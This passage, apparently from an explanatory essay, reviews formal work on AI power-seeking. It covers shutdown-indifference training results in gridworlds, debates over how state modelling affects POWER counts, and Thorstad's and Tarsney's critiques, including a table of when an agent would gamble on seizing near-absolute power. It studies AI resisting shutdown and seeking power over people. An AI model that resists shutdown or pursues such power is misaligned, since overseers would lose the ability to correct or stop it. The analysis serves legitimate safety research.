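Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most coin value the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m makes the best coin in a short run worth as much as the best coin in a long run.

In the first run, both lengths have a factor of 1. If the agent presses the button in each of the first ten runs, the factor in the eleventh is 0.59 for a long run and 1.69 for a short one. Always choosing the same length is therefore a bad policy. The agent can't alternate either, because it has no memory of earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in either case.

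They measured indifference by entropy, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After about 131,000 runs of training in the main example, the averages were:

| | Indifference | Approximate split between lengths | Usefulness |
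|---|---|---|---|
| Default agents | 0.199 | 97% long, 3% short | 0.936 |
| Agents with the altered reward | 0.995 | Within a few points of 50–50 | 0.900 |

The altered reward removed almost all of the preference for the long run. Thornley and colleagues describe the loss in performance as small, because the agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default ones. But their measure of usefulness doesn't fall when an agent chooses a run with less to collect. An agent that collects 3 half the time and 2 otherwise averages 2.5, about a sixth less than one that always collects 3.

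In a real task, designers may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m in a gridworld with one coin worth 1 and another worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Indifference stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A value of 0.5 is fairly lopsided, equivalent to choosing one length 89% of the time. Lowering λ would strengthen the pressure to vary lengths, but in long series it also produced very large rewards and unstable training.

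Thornley and colleagues defend using an agent that presses a button half the time as a model for one that accepts shutdown. They say that these agents choose between certain outcomes, while real agents would mostly choose between risky ones. They argue that if an agent is willing to leave the length of a run to chance, it would be odd for it to give something up to change the odds, so it would not resist shutdown when resisting required such a sacrifice. This step relies on further assumptions about how advanced agents choose, and the experiments don't test it, because the button always works in these gridworlds. Thornley and colleagues plan to train agents in predictable gridworlds and then test them in ones where the button works only some of the time.

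## How the count of exits depends on the way an environment is modelled

In a small gridworld, it is fairly clear what the states are. In other environments, a modeller has to decide when two situations count as different states. That decision can change how many exits an action leaves reachable, and so how often the action is optimal.

### One exit drawn as many

Suppose a fork has exit A on the left and exit B on the right, both two steps from Start, and only the exits give reward. If reward is IID, each side is optimal with probability 1/2. Now suppose exit B is a room with a lamp, and the agent sets the lamp to one of m colours as it enters, though nobody cares which. A modeller could leave the lamp out and draw one exit on the right, or include it and draw m exits.

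If each of the m exits gets its own IID reward, going right is optimal with probability m/(m + 1), as in the earlier fork with many exits on the right. This probability is 10/11 for ten colours and 1000/1001 for a thousand. If the exits all share one reward, it is 1/2 for any m. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the right corridor's POWER is also m/(m + 1) with separate rewards and 1/2 with a shared reward.

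Rewards could also depend on the colour only a little. Suppose A's reward is a uniform draw between 0 and 1. On the right, a share w of the reward comes from a separate uniform draw for each colour, and the rest comes from one uniform draw for the room. The best colour's draw averages m/(m + 1), so

P(going right is optimal) = (1 − w)/2 + w × m/(m + 1)

| Share of reward that depends on colour | 1 colour | 10 colours | 1,000 colours |
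|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

With a 1% share, even an unlimited number of colours can't raise the probability above 0.505.

The agent also has to control the colour. If the lamp's colour is random, going right gives the average of the colours' rewards. When rewards are drawn uniformly, this average is higher than A's reward half the time for any m.

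Counting over orbits, the reshufflings of one set of rewards, has the same problem. Suppose the left exit, A, has a reward of 10 and the right exit, B, has a reward of 0. Swapping the rewards gives a second case, so each exit is optimal in one of the two. If B is split into two states by colour, the rewards are 10, 0 and 0, and going right is optimal in two of the three cases. Both of those cases give the two colours different rewards, which is impossible in the original graph because B is a single state there.

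### A blog that nobody reads

The forum user ofer, who also raised the problem of non-terminal self-loops, gave a version of this objection in the comment thread *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (TurnTrout is Turner's username). In ofer's example, a student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, even if they lead to the same career.

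Suppose we add such a blog to the earlier fork, which has exit A on the left and exits B and C on the right. The agent has two buttons at every step. In the right corridor, one button leads to B and the other to C, while in the left corridor both lead to A. Without the blog, going right is optimal for 2/3 of IID reward functions. With the blog, reaching A by the first button and reaching A by the second button are separate states. Both corridors then lead to two exits and have a POWER of 2/3 under uniform rewards, and going right is optimal for only half of IID reward functions.

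A longer blog post turns the graph into a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. Any two states at the same time step have identical trees below them, so they have the same POWER under IID reward. In a finite tree, this equality holds only within a time step, because later states have fewer choices left. ofer's short version of the argument, that all states have equal POWER, therefore needs that restriction. But states at the same time step are the ones an agent compares when it chooses a move.

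Turner first replied that the tree implied an infinite state space, which the theorems don't cover, and ofer answered that a finite tree with self-loops at the ends works just as well. Turner also called the blog a "really weird" modelling choice. In ofer's view, the blog isn't essential, because the same thing happens in any sufficiently complex environment. If a state records the position of every atom, different sequences of actions will lead to different states even without a blog.

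If the student can die, a blog may have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent first chooses between shutting down and staying on, and staying on gives it ten more two-way choices that all end in the same room. Without a blog, each option has one exit. With a blog that stops at shutdown, there is still one exit for shutting down, but there are 1,024 exits for staying on, one for each possible record. With IID reward and γ near 1, shutting down is then optimal for about 0.1% of reward functions, compared with 50% without the blog. To keep the two options equal, the blog would have to keep recording the buttons a deactivated agent tries to press. In a later discussion, ofer accepted that the tree argument doesn't apply where the agent can lose its ability to influence the environment.

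### Who decides what the states are

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, also on his own site as *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner writes that he used to accept the objection but now thinks it is wrong. His example is a graph in which going down leads to one terminal state and going right leads to three. With IID reward and γ near 1, going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. A critic could say that the state below is really a million states that look alike to us, in which case going right would be optimal for only 3/1,000,003 of reward functions.

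He points out that a trained policy receives an observation and returns an action, and that its designers must choose how to encode both. For example, the observation could be a game screen and the action a number from 1 to 10. If the observations satisfy the Markov condition, the encoding and the environment's dynamics together determine the MDP.

Turner accepts that optimal policies in Pac-Man would tend to die immediately if the agent's observations and rewards could distinguish "5 googolplex" versions of death by the red ghost. A critic might claim that this death really is that many terminal states, but Turner replies that this is a checkable claim about the encoding and that it is false.

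A commenter called Adam replied that someone still chooses the encoding. One could describe Pac-Man with three states: the starting position, being caught by the ghost, and surviving indefinitely. Escaping and dying would then each lead to one exit. The Markov condition allows this, because a state that leads only to itself always satisfies it. Adam thought practical needs would rule out the extremes, since an agent with three states can't play the game well and a model with a state for every possible blog is needlessly complicated. He expected the models in between to be mostly similar, probably with the same power-seeking actions.

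Turner agreed that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. He proposed predicting what agents will do by starting from the real dynamics, considering the encodings designers might use, choosing a distribution over reward functions for each encoding, and then applying the theorems. For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the agent's camera can't see the lamp's colour, and a 30% chance that it sees ten colours whose rewards are IID. Going right is then optimal with probability 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 10/11, or about 62%. Turner thought it plausible that the encoding would make little difference in practice, but he did not claim this.

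In Pac-Man, the number of terminal states depends on what the game displays after a death. In Turner's version, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the board, so dying with different numbers of pellets left leads to different terminal states. A blank screen would merge them into one. His claim about the first move holds with either display, because immediately running into the ghost leads to only one final configuration.

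### Which rewards go with the graph

Turner is right about the graph. Whether the lamp's colour is part of the state is a factual question about a particular agent, which its designers settle when they choose its camera. But the graph doesn't determine whether rewards depend on the colour. If each new state inherits the reward of the state it came from, redrawing the graph doesn't change which moves are optimal.

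The original objection was about rewards. In the blog, ofer argued for using a well-chosen reward distribution, because IID reward makes POWER depend on arbitrary details of the graph.

Turner and ofer later discussed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text in the conversation, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. They agreed that POWER is constant here under IID reward. Turner thought this was the correct result, because nothing can reduce the chatbot's ability to send text, so most reward functions don't favour any particular kind of message. But ofer was thinking of a chatbot rewarded for the money a customer pays, in a world modelled down to its atoms. If some message could hack the customer and eventually take over most of the world's computers, an optimal policy might send it.

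Turner objected that this was a single reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. In reply, ofer said that real AI systems won't have rewards drawn uniformly from all possible functions, and that simple functions should get more weight, under something like Occam's razor. "Money received" is a simple reward function in a world of atoms, but almost no IID reward function in that world resembles it. By this stage they mostly agreed about the graph but disagreed about which reward functions to count.

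### From more exits to disempowered people

Thorstad's objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the graph and the rewards. He asks whether the theorems support the argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. That argument, he says, requires "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain aims so strongly that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful for many goals, or even that many agents seek some of it, isn't enough. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

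Thorstad calls the first problem premise shifting, meaning that the theorems prove something other than what the argument needs. For example, if exit A of the fork is shutdown, B is planting trees and C is carving statues, going right is optimal for 2/3 of IID reward functions, but nobody loses anything. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that avoiding shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of the argument. It explains why people might fail to stop an agent that already wants to disempower them, but not why the agent would want to.

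Adding people to the fork could also change the count. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Suppose going right means seizing control from people and then choosing between B and C. Going left means leaving people in charge, and they then offer the agent two exits besides A. The left side has three exits and the right side has two, so leaving people in charge is optimal for 3/5 of IID reward functions.

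Gallow's results also support the earlier objection about designer neutrality. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about the designers, agents tend to pursue only a few aims: preserving their options (as in the fork), preserving their current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's objection about threat durability is that a danger matters less if it is easy to fix. In his Dreamland Problem, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

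This example is like the lamp example, except that the extra states are on the shutdown side. If exit A becomes 98 dream states with IID rewards, while B and C remain on the right, going left is optimal with probability 98/100. If the dream states share one reward, the probability is 1/3, the same as when A was a single exit.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat has an easy fix. If they say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

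Dreamland wouldn't help much in practice. If only 10% of the reward depends on which dream the agent has, even an unlimited number of dreams raises the probability of going left from 33% to only 37%. Designers who could make an agent care strongly about the differences between dreams could presumably also make it value shutdown, which would be simpler.

The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. A defender of the theorems can reasonably say that people write reward functions that distinguish trees from statues but not one dream about sheep from another. But this answer relies on information about people's goals, which the graph doesn't contain.

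### Could the agent easily have had other values?

In his later paper, Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from reshuffled rewards. They would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them, for example after slightly different training.

Thorstad doubts that counting the ways of assigning values to options shows how likely an agent is to have particular preferences. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have had those values swapped. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping her would be best in only a quarter of the possible assignments instead of half, but he would hardly be more likely to have turned out a criminal.

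How much extra options matter depends on how training goes wrong. Suppose designers want the agent to choose A, the only exit on the left, and in 1% of cases training scrambles the rewards of all the exits at random. With one exit on the right, the agent goes right in 0.5% of cases. With a thousand, it goes right in about 1%. Now suppose instead that errors affect each exit on the right independently, and each has a 0.1% chance of being rewarded above A. The agent then goes right in 0.1% of cases with one exit and in 63% with a thousand, because a single overvalued exit is enough to make it go right.

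Thorstad's example is closer to the first kind of error, since the same concern for the old lady rules out robbery, blackmail and murder. He expects a superintelligent agent to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect training data. Neither he nor Turner and colleagues estimate how often training would fail to teach this, or whether its errors would be independent.

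### Wise fools and scruples

Thorstad's 2024 paper also raises two objections about the agent itself. The first, the "wise fool" problem, is that the theorems are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only a small part of human thinking. The second is that an agent trained by simple rewards may develop much richer internal processes than the rewards suggest.

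This objection doesn't much affect the fork, because the MDP describes the environment and the result applies to anyone who picks the exit they value most, however sophisticated their reasons. It applies more to the way the model represents values. An agent that has promised somebody not to go right may care about its own past actions, which a reward on the present state can't express. Including the promise in the state would solve this, but it would also change the graph, as the blog did.

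The other objection, amorality, is that the theorems are about agents without much moral understanding or motivation. They don't strictly exclude moral agents, since we can represent a scruple about going right as a reward of −100 on the right corridor, and an agent with this reward will go left. But the orbit contains just as many reward functions with −100 on the left corridor. So in the count, a scruple against seizing power is no more likely than a scruple against leaving people alone.

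Thorstad thinks existing language models give us reason to expect better. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but answering a hypothetical question is different from acting under pressure to achieve a goal.

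### Three strengths of instrumental convergence

Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions and tries to recover what is right about the idea in a more general framework. He replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which the agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in one of several outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility, so the framework doesn't require discounted rewards. At any point in the tree, the agent's options are the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.

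He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely they are, no region of possible utilities may have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly not be indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities don't have to be independent. An aim is then instrumentally convergent in one of three strengths:

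- **Weak:** a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that ranks higher on this aim.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose that option.
- **Absolute:** it chooses that option with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney then proves how strongly agents pursue four kinds of power:

| Kind of power | What the more powerful option offers | Convergence |
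|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other option's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other option's lotteries, with room to shift each a little towards any outcome | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

The fork is a case of permuted inclusion. Going left gives A for certain, while going right gives B, C or any mixture of them. Swapping A with B turns the left side's only lottery into one of those on the right. Tarsney's result therefore shows only that going right is at least as likely as going left, although the probability of going right is 2/3 when the three outcomes all have different utilities.

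The general guarantee is weak because an extra option may be useful only to agents that would have chosen that side anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of one outcome, 1/3 of a second and 1/6 of a third. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down, so each choice has probability 1/2 even though going down offers an extra lottery.

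Interiority is stronger because every agent with a preference gains something. Suppose one option leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability, and another lets the agent raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the second option and raise the probability of its favourite.

Tarsney suggests, with some idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. If so, no agent strictly prefers to die. In Turner and colleagues' MDP model, however, shutting down can be strictly best, because the agent can get the Off state's reward only by being off.

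Inclusion also holds when the model includes the lamp. If one option offers everything another does and more, no agent does worse by choosing it, whatever the agent's utilities and however many exits the modeller draws. The permuted relations do depend on the number of exits, because they treat outcomes as interchangeable. In Tarsney's framework, splitting B into a thousand coloured outcomes makes going right almost certain, just as it does with IID reward.

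### Choices that power can't rank

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so the possibilities one option leaves open rarely include all those the other does. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all decision trees by power can be even weakly convergent if a random agent must also be strictly more likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two options that aren't tied.

His counterexample has ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one, with utilities of 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 11/12 from the other option. An agent that likes just one outcome gets 1/4 from making it more likely and 1/9 from ruling out something else. The probability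 conditions allow almost all agents to be of the first type, or almost all to be of the second, so they don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

A measure like POWER can still rank the two options because it assumes a particular distribution of utilities. If utilities are independent uniform draws, the average best attainable utility is about 0.57 for making an outcome more likely and 0.55 for ruling one out.

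### Near-absolute power

The ranking problem disappears if one option gives the agent absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every lottery the agent could get elsewhere. No expected utility maximiser prefers anything else to it, and by continuity, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. He expects it to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky.

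He leaves it to future work to calculate how often agents would take such risks. A simple version is easy to work out. Suppose an agent can choose the best of k outcomes for certain, with independent uniform utilities between 0 and 1. Alternatively, it can attempt to gain power over so many outcomes that the best has a utility of nearly 1. The attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise gives a utility of 0. The agent should make the attempt if its best safe outcome is worth less than p, which has probability p^k:

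| Outcomes already available | 50% chance of success | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.003% | 37% |

An agent with ten good options rarely takes a gamble with an even chance of success, but it usually takes one that is almost certain to succeed. Tarsney argues more generally that near-absolute power is tempting unless the agent's other prospects are already very good or pursuing it has serious drawbacks. The percentages also depend on how outcomes are counted, since treating the lamp's colours as separate outcomes would increase k.

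### Where Thorstad and Tarsney differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Tarsney and Thorstad arises because they address claims of different strength. Tarsney argues that power is useful to agents with unknown goals, and Thorstad denies that anyone has shown that agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity, so they can both be right. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones, or that these systems will be difficult to align.

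They also agree that an agent can gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

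Thorstad and Tarsney seem to disagree about how attractive great power is. Thorstad says most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, and not just because they would expect to fail. In Tarsney's model, an agent with absolute power could choose the outcome it would have preferred anyway, so it loses nothing by having the power. The model leaves out agents that dislike the power itself or the actions needed to get it. Tarsney acknowledges that such preferences would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, he thinks we should consider an aversion to seeking power no more likely than an attraction to it. Thorstad's example of the old lady is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the way people and AI systems acquire their values may make some preferences much more likely than their opposites.

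Tarsney and Thorstad also ask for different amounts of evidence. Tarsney writes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so for him the exact probabilities in a sense don't matter. Thorstad thinks a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a correspondingly strong argument, especially when governments and funders act on it.
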